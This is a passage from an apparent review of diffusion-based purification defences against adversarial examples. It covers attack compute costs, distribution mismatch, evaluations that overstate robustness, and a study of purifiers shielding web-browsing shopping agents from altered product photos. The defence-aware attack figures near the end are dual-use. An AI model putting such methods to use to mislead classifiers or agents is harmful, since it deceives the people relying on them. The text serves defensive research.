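Kassis and colleagues conclude that current diffusion purification is "not a viable response" to adversarial examples. That is fair if the builder needs reliable protection, but about 40% accuracy under attack is still much better than an undefended classifier's 0%, and attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation. In one ImageNet test by Liu and colleagues, the strongest attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images, or 1.3 card-hours per image. A forger with a single valuable target could easily spend that much computing time.

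### Unfamiliar images

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* attributes the mismatch between purifier and classifier on unfamiliar images to a difference in training. Developers usually train a classifier on recoloured, rotated and blended images so that it learns to ignore such changes. They avoid this with diffusion models, which would then generate unnatural pictures. A recoloured photograph may therefore resemble the classifier's training data but not the purifier's.

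The paper tests this by giving ImageNet photographs the colours of 20 other pictures. Three diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP, the paper's own purifier, which learns directly to turn attacked images back into clean ones. Purifiers also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 80.9% to 78.0% with MAEP and to about 70% with DiffPure.

Replacing DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model with one trained on CIFAR-100 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 89.5% to 69.0%, but raised its clean accuracy from 89.6% to 94.5%. The reverse swap had the same effects. Clean accuracy should have fallen if purifiers always pulled unfamiliar images towards their own training data. The mismatched purifiers may have altered the images less, which would preserve both clean images and attacks. The figures for the swapped models are all multiples of half a point,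 so they may come from only a few hundred images.

None of the attacks in that paper was adaptive, so MAEP's high scores under attack are weak evidence of how the purifier would do against an informed attacker. This limitation doesn't affect the colour tests, which used clean images. Training the classifier on denoised images, as a two-stage pipeline does, should reduce the mismatch for familiar inputs. But if the hospital bought a scanner with different contrast, the images would be unfamiliar to both networks, and the denoiser would alter them before they reached the classifier.

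### Current practice

Evaluation has improved unevenly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which presents a purifier, notes that the standard version of AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion models, and uses full gradients in its comparison with adversarial training. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still uses BPDA because calculating exact gradients is so demanding. In the image tests by Du and colleagues, using BPDA made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was, so the audio results could be similarly inflated.

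In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) test purifiers placed in front of AI agents that read web pages and choose products. Even without an attack, the agent's accuracy at reading text in photographs fell by 35.7 points when the purifier shrank them to the diffusion model's usual size, compared with 4.0 points when it cleaned them in full-size tiles.

On 60 shop pages with a visibly altered product photo, the agent chose correctly 85% of the time with the purifier in place. With JPEG compression and other simple methods that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did, it chose correctly at most 40% of the time. The attackers in these tests knew the agent's model but not the defence. Knowing the defence can make an attack much more effective. In an earlier test cited by Lin and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced an attack's success rate from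 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% once the attacker took the compression into account.
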